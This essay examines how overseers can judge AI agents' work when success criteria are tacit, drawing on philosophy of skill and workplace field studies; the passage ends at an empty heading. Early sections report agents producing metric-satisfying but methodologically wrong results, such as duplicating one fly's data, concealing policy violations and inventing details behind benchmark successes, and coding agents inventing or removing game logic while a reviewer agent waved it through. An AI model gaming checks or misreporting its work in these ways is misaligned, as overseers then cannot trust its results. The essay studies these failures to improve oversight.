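# Overseeing AI agents in work whose success criteria are tacit

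## What it means to oversee work that no metric fully captures

An AI agent takes a goal from a user, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools, for instance by running code, editing files or searching the web. The user needs a way to judge whether the result is acceptable. A program can fully check some work, but it can check much skilled work only in part, because practitioners recognise a good result more readily than they can say what makes it good. An agent may therefore do well on the stated criteria and still do the job badly.

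*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a small example from a computational biology lab. The lab was building a benchmark, a set of repeatable tasks for comparing agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary lab chores. One task used video data from an experiment that exposed fruit flies to a small LED light. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare movement with the light on and off. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the benchmark's tolerance, so a team that checked only the file would have passed it.

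The scientists also reviewed how the agent had arrived at the numbers. The lab's norm is "compute per fly, then average", but the agent had not computed averages for each fly. It had picked one fly with a heavily labelled track and in effect duplicated that fly's data to stand in for the whole group. This fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, and the result was, in a phrase from the fieldwork, "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

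An agent can deserve to fail even when it gets the right number. Suppose five flies move at 4, 6, 10, 14 and 16 millimetres per second. Their mean is 10, so an agent that copies the third fly's speed reports the right number, while one that copies the first reports 4. Both discard the spread between the flies, and without it no one can tell whether the light affects flies in general or only affected that one. The benchmark had a known answer to compare with, but a scientist who gives an agent fresh data has none and must judge the result mostly by the procedure.

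The scientists here acted as the *overseer*, meaning the person, team or system that decides whether an agent's work is acceptable and what the agent may do next. They applied a *success criterion*, a written or unwritten standard that practitioners of a trade use to judge whether work is good. The tolerance check was an *explicit metric*, a stated measure of success that someone outside the trade can apply. The agent's file was a *metric-satisfying imitation*, work that scores well on the explicit metric but that competent practitioners would reject if they saw all of it and how it was made. The last condition matters because an expert who saw only the fly file would have had no reason to reject it. "Imitation" does not imply deceit here, and nothing in the case suggests that the agent was trying to fool anybody.

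*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline and a retailer, by having a model check the full transcripts against the companies' written policies. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation, such as a misstated policy or an invented detail. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a higher rate on a related benchmark. Of 58 runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a perfect outcome score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. That number probably overstates the harm, because the rules included a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and breaking that rule often makes no difference to the outcome. Still, outcome scoring in both studies missed violations of rules that the agents had been given in writing.

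### Three signals for training and grading

Developers grade agents' work using human preferences, programs and rubrics. They often use the same grades to compare agents and to train them. In reinforcement learning, the grade becomes a reward, and each round of training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

According to the history in *RubricHub* (2026), human preferences came into use first. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers can then train a second model to predict those choices and use its predictions as the reward. The raters don't have to explain their choices, so in principle the reward can reflect standards they could not put into words, but it also reflects any misjudgments they made because they missed something.

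Where a program can check the output, it gives a much firmer signal, for example by running a test suite on the agent's code or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. This requires a task with an answer that a program can recognise. Even then, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the check does not settle what to reward besides correctness, or how much.

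Rubrics extend grading to work without a single right answer. A *rubric* is a list of written criteria that a person or a model scores separately. A language model that does the grading is called a *model judge*. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of judging a research paper with three signals. A program can check whether the experiments reproduce, a written criterion can cover whether the paper compares itself with appropriate baselines, and a model can learn to judge elegance of presentation from examples of what readers prefer.

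Rubrics for professional work can be long. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 investment-banking tasks from a benchmark whose tasks take a banker five hours on average. The median task had 104 criteria. Two practising bankers, independently judging each criterion as met or unmet, agreed 92.1% of the time. That is good agreement, but the two experts still disagreed on about one criterion in thirteen. Model judges make further errors. Some developers therefore combine rubric scores with program checks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, combines them in a ratio of nine to one, using the program checks to guard against outputs that earn reward without being good.

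The worry behind that anchor is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people or systems are rewarded for raising it. The fly case shows a gap that optimisation could exploit, though it is not an example of the law, since a single lucky run involves no optimisation. An agent rewarded for every file within tolerance would have no incentive to give up a shortcut that often produced such files.

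### Why a criterion may be missing from the metric

A metric can omit a success criterion because nobody has written it down, because checking it takes too many resources, or because it cannot be written down. The three cases look alike from the outside because each results in high-scoring work that a practitioner would reject, but they need different remedies.

Sometimes the criterion is just *unwritten*, because the people who built the metric took it for granted or had never seen work that violated it. The fly benchmark is close to this case, since the lab's norm can be stated in five words but passing depended only on the final numbers. The remedy is to write the criterion down and test for it, perhaps by requiring a table of averages for each fly along with the summary. Practitioners can help most here by looking at failures, because bad work often prompts them to state a rule they would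 not have thought to list beforehand.

A criterion may also be clear but too expensive or laborious to check. Dücker and colleagues used only 24 tasks from a pool of 100 because their budget for human judging allowed no more. Checking an agent's procedure can take even more work. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. To audit that answer, an overseer would have had to read something the length of a research paper. Writing more criteria doesn't solve this problem and may worsen it, since each new one must also be checked. Easier or cheaper checks help, as does checking a random sample thoroughly or making agents leave records that a person can follow. A verifier that Dücker and colleagues built matched the accuracy of the strongest existing one at a fifth of the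 price.

The hardest case is a criterion that *cannot be written down*, or not in a form that someone outside the trade could apply. Mathematicians may agree that one proof is elegant and another clumsy, yet every list of features they offer fits some clumsy proofs and excludes some elegant ones. The overseer then has to bring in people who can make the judgment, or train a model on many examples of their judgments, rather than write a longer rubric. Either way, the overseer has to accept that neither the people nor the model can fully justify a verdict. Much of the philosophical literature on tacit knowledge, which people show in doing or judging without having put it into words, concerns the disputed question of whether any criterion is really of this kind.

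If a company treats a standard that can't be written down as one that just hasn't been written down yet, it will keep adding lines to its rubric, and its agents will keep satisfying them without necessarily meeting the standard. But experts also say "you just have to know" when nobody has pressed them for a rule, and an overseer who believes them too early will pay for expert review that a ten-line script could have replaced.

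### Work that a machine can check

Some work seems not to have this problem. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step. If the proof passes, the theorem as written is true, and nobody has to understand the proof to know that. Agents have done extremely well under these conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, around 45% of them with some Lean code.

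Somebody still has to judge whether the statement in the code is the theorem that mathematicians had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, but Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and zero plus zero is zero. A competent reader spots this quickly. Checking is harder for an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The definitions behind its statement run to about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 came with code that did not contain the paper's main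 theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

Mathematicians also want more than correctness. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that the value of formalising an already accepted theorem lies "beyond mere correctness", in code that others can build on and concepts that fit better than the old ones. They describe how a company used AI to formalise a result on sphere packing that a team of mathematicians was already working on. When the team tried to clean up the AI's code for its own version, it found that starting again was easier.

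Work on old video games allows a similar check. In "matching decompilation", hobbyists write source code that compiles into a program identical to the original game, byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from October 2026, attributes agents' recent success at this largely to the "answer key", because an agent can repeatedly compare its attempt with the original for hours without a human grader.

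In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes setting three agents to rebuild a first-person shooter and a fourth to review their code. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, which started up and loaded its maps. The code was very readable but wrong, because agents had invented logic or removed logic they deemed unnecessary. The reviewing agent had let these deviations through whenever a comment in the code offered a justification. Heumann concluded that the team had "never properly defined 'correctness'", and the team decided it needed an automatic pass-or-fail comparison with the original game. By October, 83% of the functions matched byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. The team could turn its unwritten criterion into a test because the original game already existed, whereas a banker's client has no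 finished copy of the right presentation to compare with.

Even here, hobbyists have standards that the byte check doesn't cover. Willison (2025) quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, saying that a good match should also look like something a developer of that era "would plausibly have written". Two pieces of code can compile to the same bytes even if only one meets this standard.

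The same hobby also provides an example of Goodhart's law. The website decomp.dev tracked dozens of projects with a percentage meter, which crept upwards as volunteers matched each game's functions, as GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* explains. In October 2026 the site's founder announced that it would close. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the founder's complaint that AI had turned the work into "a hollow numbers game", made worse by people who only wanted to see the number rise. The byte check still worked, but the meter had also been a sign of patient human effort and an active community. No one had needed to measure these separately while only patient humans could raise the meter.

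Most professional work has less to be checked against than a proof or a game does, and an overseer who has to accept or reject it faces two questions. The first is which of the practitioners' judgments are hard to turn into an explicit metric, and for which of the three reasons. The second is how the overseer could tell competent work from an imitation that merely satisfies the metric when the metric is incomplete.

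## Philosophical arguments that skilled judgment goes beyond its rules

Philosophers have offered several arguments that skill involves more than the rules people can state for it. They differ in strength, and fewer than one might expect show that a standard cannot be written down. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave one of the best-known arguments in a 1945 address to the Aristotelian Society in London.

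### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule or truth that guides it. He called people who held this view intellectualists.

1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is also something people do, and they can do it well or badly. A chess player may call to mind a maxim that does not fit the position.
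3. So considering the rule intelligently requires first considering another rule, about which rules to consider and how.
4. The same goes for that second rule, and for every rule after it.
5. Nobody could ever finish these preliminaries, so nobody could ever act intelligently. People plainly do, so the supposition is false.

Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point in *Acting Automatically* with the example of an instruction sheet that calls for a screwdriver. The reader has to know what a screw is and how to use the tool. A second sheet could explain that, but reading it would also take skill, so at some point a person must be able to do something without instructions.

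Ryle also imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it, and more maxims would not help him.

The maxims may still be true and complete. Ryle thought it "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Izaak Walton wrote down principles of fishing and Mrs Beeton principles of cooking, and learners benefit from both. Ryle called such rules "banisters for toddlers". So a bank could in principle write a complete and correct rubric for client presentations and still need a competent person to apply it. The regress argument is about applying criteria, though people often cite it as if it were about stating them.

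Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Carl Ginet's reply to Ryle's regress argument. Ginet argues that someone leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without stopping to consider it. If people can act on facts without considering them, the regress never starts. Brian Weatherson has revived the regress in a form that doesn't mention considering. Applying the right maxim is itself an intelligent performance, so if every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and all know-how is knowledge of facts, each use of a fact requires knowledge of another. Intellectualists can answer that using a fact well may be evidence of know-how without being guided by further know-how, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. The original regress still seems to defeat the picture of skill as silently consulting a manual, which is what Ryle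 had in mind when he spoke of "knowledge-that", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*.

For an overseer, the more useful part of the address may be its distinction between drill and training. Drill can make a circus seal perform complicated tricks, but the seal only satisfies its trainer's criteria and does not apply any itself. Training makes a person, in Ryle's words, "a judge of his own performance", who can notice and correct mistakes. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle describes how a spectator could tell whether a marksman is skilled. One bull's-eye could be luck, so the spectator also looks at his later shots, his past record, his explanations and the advice he gives to others. The agent's result in the fruit fly benchmark was comparable to a single bull's-eye.

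### Wittgenstein on applying a rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) extends the problem of applying rules to a rule that seems to leave no room for judgment. A teacher asks a pupil to write out a series by adding 2 each time. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. The earlier numbers fit both the teacher's understanding of the instruction and the pupil's, so they cannot establish which is correct.

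Any finite list of examples fits infinitely many formulas. The series 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, fits both 2n and 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), because the added product is zero for each of the first four terms. The fifth term is 10 under the first formula and 34 under the second. The teacher could give the pupil the right formula, but the pupil would still have to apply it, and any explanation of its symbols would use more symbols, which he could also interpret in an unexpected way. Wittgenstein stated the paradox as "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because every action fits the rule under some interpretation.

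Wittgenstein still thought that rules have meaning. He wrote that there must be a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp in what they do from case to case. Saul Kripke took him to hold that only the agreement of a community makes an application of a rule correct. Others think Wittgenstein was rejecting the assumption that following a rule always means interpreting it. On both readings, the words of a rule guide people who have already learned a practice.

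The same is true of a line in a rubric. "The presentation flags all material risks" leaves open whether a pending lawsuit is material. A threshold, such as 5% of annual revenue, would help, but someone would still have to estimate what the lawsuit could cost. The two bankers in the study by Dücker and colleagues disagreed even though they had the same wording. Wittgenstein's argument cannot explain their disagreement, however, because it applies equally to adding 2, where competent people hardly ever disagree. It shows that every criterion depends on a practice, but not which practices are stable enough to use for grading.

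Wittgenstein thought that judging whether someone's expression of feeling is genuine is harder than arithmetic. He thought some people are better at it than others, and that a learner can improve through experience and well-chosen tips. In his view, there are rules for it, but they don't form a system, and only experienced people can apply them correctly.

### Polanyi on clues and connoisseurs

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, tried to explain how people can make such judgments without being able to give their grounds. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) distinguishes two kinds of awareness. People have *focal* awareness of what they are attending to and *subsidiary* awareness of what they rely on to attend to it. For example, someone exploring a dark room with a stick at first feels the stick jerking against their hand. With practice, they feel the objects at its far end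 instead. They still have subsidiary awareness of the pressure on their palm, which they now use as a clue to those objects.

On this account, nobody can be aware of the same clue in both ways at once. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. Someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to their lips and tongue finds that it loses its meaning. People also recognise a face by relying on its features without attending to each one, and their descriptions of a friend would fit millions of strangers. Polanyi thought that doctors learn to recognise diseases, and taxonomists learn to identify insects, in much the same way, by practising under a teacher.

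Polanyi called this kind of evaluative skill connoisseurship. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* gives wine tasting and reading X-rays as examples, and quotes Polanyi's view that it "cannot ever be fully specified in terms of explicit rules". Apprentices acquire it by watching and copying a master, and so pick up rules that the master doesn't know he follows.

Some of Polanyi's evidence supports a weaker claim. In one type of experiment, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them electric shocks after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones predicted them. Yet the syllables were easy to observe once someone had identified them, and some subjects in a related experiment worked out how to avoid the shocks deliberately. So a person who can't state a clue now may be able to state it later. Polanyi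 accepted this, and also that motion studies can identify the muscular acts in a skill. He replied that a list of the parts leaves out the knack of putting them together, which the learner has to discover. This is similar to Ryle's point about the chess maxims.

If Polanyi is right about attention, asking an expert to score a hundred criteria may change what the expert notices, because each criterion draws attention to a part and away from the whole. But he also thought that examining the parts of a whole deepens understanding if one then puts them back together, so his theory does not imply that checklists are always harmful.

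The examples also conflate tacit skill with tacit success criteria, which an overseer needs to distinguish. Chicken sexing is a popular illustration of tacit skill. According to *tacit knowledge* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, a newly qualified sexer sorts 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy, and one with years of practice sorts 1,000 to 1,400 an hour with 98% accuracy. Accuracy can be measured here because others can check a chick's sex. The sexer's method may be tacit, but the success criterion is explicit, so a hatchery could grade a machine by counting its errors. There is no comparable fact against which to check a wine judge's verdict. The problem of oversight is most serious when the success criterion is tacit, whether or not the skill is.

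### The reply that knowing how is knowing a fact

For decades most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction. Then Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. They began with grammar. To know where the station is, Hannah must know a truth that answers the question "where is the station?" By the same analysis, she knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride.

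An obvious difficulty with this view is that Hannah could watch a cycling instructor, learn that *that* is a way for her to ride, and still fall off at once. Stanley and Williamson replied that to know how to ride, she must know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of it in a way that connects with action. People can know a fact in one way and not another. The philosopher John Perry described a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for whoever has the leaking bag, until he realises that he has it. He already knew that some shopper was making a mess, but not that he was that shopper.

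Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the comparison fails. We naturally say that the shopper would stop if only he thought about the culprit differently, but nobody would say that Fred, who can't wiggle his ears, would manage it if he thought about the wiggling a little differently. Glick also suspects that the skill explains the way of thinking, rather than the reverse, since a cyclist may be able to think of riding as "doing this" only because she has already learned to ride. Another critic, John Koethe, charges that the practical mode is just know-how under a new name. Glick finds that charge inconclusive, since intellectualists could deny that knowing how to do something brings the ability to do it, but he thinks this reply makes the practical mode even more mysterious.

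Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A program breaks a task into operations that the system can already carry out. This is easier to understand, but it seems to base know-how on basic abilities, which is close to what Ryle's followers wanted. Noë (2005) also objects, in *Against intellectualism*, that understanding any fact already requires know-how. Understanding "red", for example, probably consists in being able to apply the word to red things, not in knowing further truths about redness. Glick acknowledges that the grammatical argument for intellectualism is hard to fault, but nobody has given a convincing account of the practical mode it seems to need.

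An overseer who must grade work doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, the fact that the skilled person knows has the form "*this* is a way for me to do it", where "this" picks out a performance. An overseer can't copy that into a rubric for someone who has never learned to see what "this" refers to. Both sides also agree that Hannah doesn't yet know how to ride a bicycle, however accurately she can describe riding. So on either theory, an agent's fluent statement of a professional standard doesn't prove that it can meet the standard.

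The dispute does affect how one describes the overseer. Stanley and Williamson say that a ski instructor may know how to perform jumps she cannot do. Noë answers that she may know only how the jumps *are done*, unless she once had the skill. Someone hiring her as a judge should care less about which description is right than about whether she can tell a good jump from a bad one, which is a separate ability and needs its own test.

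### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

So far "tacit" has covered cases as different as an unasked question and the feel of riding a bicycle. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorts such cases by what keeps the knowledge from being made explicit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of the relationships between people. An expert may be keeping a secret, not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, or find it too much trouble to write everything down, as Collins found when he studied laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser. To make such knowledge explicit, someone has to ask the right question, pay to have it written down or persuade the expert to share it. The fly lab's unwritten norm is an example.

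*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the properties of human bodies and brains, and making it explicit takes scientific research. Polanyi gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle: for a given angle of imbalance, the rider should steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. In standard physics, the radius of the curve is r = v²/(g tan θ), where v is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of lean. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 7 metres at half that speed. No rider can work this out before falling over, but Collins points out that people might be able to use the formula if gravity were weak enough for them to fall slowly. The limit is human reaction time, which doesn't constrain a machine with fast sensors.

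*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through city traffic also requires knowing who gives way to whom, what a driver's glance means and how much pushing in the locals will tolerate. These conventions vary between cities and change over time. To make them explicit, someone would have to write them down along with how people would extend them to situations that have not yet arisen. Collins doesn't see how anyone could do this, and thinks individuals acquire such knowledge only by taking part in the life of the group.

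Judgments in real occupations often mix these kinds. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe how Collins sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. One respondent called it "professionally done", but the physicists decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper read like other crankish attacks on relativity. Much of this knowledge is relational, since someone could compile a list of respectable journals or even compute an index of self-citation. But Collins and Thorne observe that it would be hard to set the cut-off for such an index. It would save the physicists some work without replacing their sense of what their field takes seriously.

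It is less clear that collective knowledge is impossible to state. Collins's argument shows that no list of conventions would stay complete, but neither do most rubrics that people find useful. An overseer could update the list every year and accept some errors. The argument is stronger where exceptions are frequent and have serious consequences.

### Salutes, greetings and bad news

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch offer a way to identify the parts of a job that depend on collective knowledge. They call an action *mimeomorphic* if repeating the same movements reproduces it, as with a military salute. In a *polimorphic* action, such as a greeting, the movements have to change with the social setting. A hug that suits an old friend will not suit a judge in court. Collins and Thorne write that the same movement in a different setting may come across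 as "a joke, hostile, mad, or foreign".

Suppose a solicitor has to tell a client that their appeal has failed and they owe £40,000 in costs. Quoting the right sum, attaching the judgment and giving the payment deadline are close to mimeomorphic, since the solicitor must do them the same way for every client, and a program could check most of this work. Breaking the news is polimorphic. A property developer with ten appeals running may want a two-line email with the figure first. A retired teacher who has staked her savings on the case may need a phone call, and time to take in the result before the solicitor mentions money. If the solicitor swapped the two approaches, the developer would find the call patronising and the teacher would find the email callous, even if all the facts were correct.

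A rubric for this task might require the message to state the outcome clearly, give the costs, express regret and explain the next step. An agent could meet all four requirements with one template. The firm might add a rule to phone private clients and email companies, but then a developer whose company will not survive the loss would get an email. It could add "phone anyone for whom the news is a serious blow", but recognising a serious blow takes the social understanding that the rule was supposed to replace.

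The overseer therefore learns little from one good message. The overseer would learn more by giving the agent the same legal facts with several different clients and asking experienced solicitors whether the messages differ in the right ways. The solicitors would quickly notice if the agent was using a template, even if each message looked acceptable alone. They would not need to write down what makes the differences right.

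### From unstated to unlearnable

A machine may be able to meet a standard that nobody can state. The economist David Autor examined a related problem in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer has to spell out each step of a task, but people perform many tasks without knowing the steps. Autor used this to explain why computers had replaced much routine clerical and factory work but left tasks that need judgment and common sense to people. He thought machines could get around this obstacle by inferring the pattern from examples, though he considered the results at the time uneven.

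Learning systems have since done much better. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, after learning from records of human games and from games against itself. Strong players often could not explain why a move looked right, but AlphaGo's programmers did not have to spell out the reasons. Like chicken sexing, however, Go has an explicit success criterion, since its rules determine who has won.

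Language is a better test because it has no final score, and the only standard is how its speakers use it. No written grammar captures everything that native speakers accept as natural, yet language models write fluent prose in many languages. So a machine can learn at least one standard that no one has fully stated and that only a community maintains. Collins and Thorne partly agree, crediting the success of neural networks to their coming "much closer to embedding themselves in human societies" than earlier AI did.

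Collins and Thorne's remaining doubt is that models rely on the written record and miss what experts say to each other. Experts at the frontier of a science settle much of what they believe in conversation within closed groups before anyone writes it down. Collins and Thorne cite a variant of the Monty Hall probability puzzle that ChatGPT failed in 2023 and that models solved a year or so later. They attribute the change to new text about the puzzle, or to manual corrections, rather than to better reasoning. That could be true of a puzzle that people discussed online, but it is a poor explanation of OpenAI's mathematics papers, which included proofs that nobody had written before. The lack of access to closed conversations still matters for professional work, but it is a gap in the data that a firm could partly close by recording and transcribing its meetings.

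Learning from examples raises Wittgenstein's problem again in practice. A model trained on letters that senior solicitors approved might learn what makes a letter considerate, or it might learn that approved letters tend to be long and mention a follow-up call. Both patterns could fit every letter in the training set, just as both formulas fit 2, 4, 6, 8. The overseer can find out which pattern the model learned only by testing it on cases where the two would lead to different letters. One can also measure whether examples capture more than a written list, as Spangher and colleagues do with their "articulability gap".

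People can reliably apply a standard to someone else's work even when nobody can state it, as face recognition shows. Polanyi mentions a British police kit of 550 slides showing eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which witnesses assembled a likeness of a suspect. The likeness was only one clue among others, but a witness who could not describe a man adequately might still pick him out of a line-up.

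Recognition depends on what the judge gets to see. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of Harry Gold, his suspected accomplice, he hesitated. According to Polanyi, Fuchs recognised Gold only when they showed him a film of Gold walking about. Someone judging an agent's work may likewise need a record of how the agent produced a file, as well as the finished file. The biologists in the fruit fly case needed that record to catch the agent's shortcut.

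Such skill may also be narrower than its owner realises. The Polynesian navigators that *tacit knowledge* describes could cross two or three hundred miles of open sea in small outrigger canoes, in almost any weather, but only in the winds and waters of their own region. On land, they could not explain how they did it. The skill an expert has gained from years of judging human colleagues' work may likewise not carry over when an agent makes mistakes that no colleague would make.

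## Field studies of how practitioners judge good work

Most of the philosophers' examples are short, and some are imaginary. Sociologists and anthropologists have studied skilled judgment in real workplaces by watching and interviewing people for weeks or months, and sometimes filming them. Most of these studies predate AI agents, but they describe in detail what practitioners leave out when they write down how to do a job.

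### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and physicists elsewhere tried to build their own. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how they learned. In the summer of 1971 Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, where he looked at the equipment and questioned the scientists at length. He later did the same at five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful builders had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned its staff or moved people between the two laboratories.

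In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes one detail the written sources left out, the distance between the capacitor that powers the laser and the top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram, which doesn't show distances, naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode. People who had seen a working laser kept the lead short by copying the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

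The distance mattered because the discharge collapses into an arc unless the pulse of current is very short. Current through a wire can rise no faster than V/L, where V is the voltage and L is the wire's inductance, which increases with length. Visitors could get the distance right by copying what they saw, without knowing the physics.

The failed lasers matched the diagram part for part, so an inspector with a checklist based on the diagram would have passed them. The builders knew they had failed because the lasers didn't lase. Collins chose the case partly because success was so easy to recognise. Building these lasers, like chicken sexing, is a tacit skill with an explicit success criterion.

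Visiting a working laboratory did not guarantee success either, since the people there did not fully understand their own lasers. One group passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked. A rubric written by the original experts would probably have required precise machining and failed the banister rail, so experts can also put unnecessary requirements into a standard.

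Scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. One told Collins that he had always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". Much of what the builders lacked was therefore relational tacit knowledge, which someone could have written down. A later article supplied scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Trying to copy someone's work seems to be a good way to find such gaps. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists repeating earlier studies and found that the attempt made the psychologists reflect on their own tacit skills and on what counts as the same experiment.

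### Photocopier technicians and their manual

Julian Orr, an anthropologist and former technician, took Xerox's training course for photocopier repair technicians in the 1980s and then went with them on calls. The technicians had large, professionally produced manuals but took some pride in leaving them behind. *Talking about Machines* (1996) describes their work as "continuous highly skilled improvisation" involving the technician, the customer and the machine.

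The manual consisted largely of decision trees, which told technicians what to test and replace but not why. In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand describes a case where this failed. Xerox had fitted one copier with an improved circuit board that no longer burned out when a component called a dicorotron short-circuited. Instead, the machine crashed with error code E053, which could have many causes. The manual's instructions for E053 never mentioned dicorotrons. Two technicians worked on the fault for four hours before they had run the machine to failure enough times to see a second code, F066, which pointed to the dicorotron. One of them then told the story to his colleagues, so they would know to keep running the machine until F066 appeared.

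Technicians also had to work out what the problem was before they could look it up. Orr watched one start a visit by going through the copies in the wastepaper bin, which showed a different fault from the one the customer had reported. About half the problems came from the way customers used the machines, such as loading paper with the curl facing the wrong way, so a lasting repair often involved tactfully teaching the customer.

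According to *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992), Xerox measured its technicians' work by the calls they took and closed, the time they needed and the parts they used. Technicians disliked "shotgunning", or replacing parts until a fault went away, because nobody learned what had caused the fault. The company's records would have shown shotgunning as a closed call with a larger bill for parts.

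Checking whether technicians followed procedure would not have helped Xerox much, because the official procedure was the manual. One technician kept his copy free of notes, in case they suggested he was giving non-standard service, and carried a separate sheet of tips for difficult repairs. This effectively hid his skill from the quality inspectors. The biologists in the fruit fly case were right to check how the agent had reached its numbers, but they knew what a good procedure looked like. An overseer who only checks that an agent followed the written procedure may reject the better work.

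### Learning to see as a professional

A written category can also fail because a beginner doesn't know what it looks like. The anthropologist Charles Goodwin filmed students at an archaeological field school in the United States. *Professional Vision* (Goodwin, 1994) describes how they had to record the colour of soil using a Munsell chart, a standard set of colour patches with holes beside them. A student wets some soil on a trowel, holds it behind the holes and looks for the closest patch. But the patches are glossy, unlike soil, and many soils fall between two patches. Students looking at the same soil sometimes disagreed, but the finished form showed only one colour and didn't record their doubt.

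In another scene, a professor, Ann, is drawing a map of the soil layers in the side of a pit while a student, Sue, calls out measurements. Ann tells her to measure "wherever there's a change in slope". Sue understands the words but can't find those places in uneven dirt, and she moves her tape to the wrong spot. Ann rephrases it as the point where the ground "stops being flat", then reaches into the pit and points to one such place after another. Ann had noticed an earlier mistake before Sue called out any numbers, because she could see where Sue was holding the tape.

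Goodwin's other case is the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. The prosecution assumed the jury would understand the video without explanation. The defence called police experts to teach the jury how an officer would see it. One divided the beating into "ten distinct" uses of force, each with its own escalation, de-escalation and period of assessment. Another, Sergeant Charles Duke, classed a slight rise in King's hips as he lay on the ground as the beginning of aggression, which in the police scheme could justify another blow. The jury acquitted the officers, though a federal jury convicted two of them the following year.

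Goodwin shows that professional categories can direct attention to one part of a scene, here King's smallest movements, and away from the men hitting him. He cannot show that the experts' scheme caused the acquittal. Rubrics direct attention in the same way. The trial also shows why an overseer can't always let practitioners set the success criterion, since they may have come to accept something that other people have good reason to condemn.

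### Panels that compare unlike things

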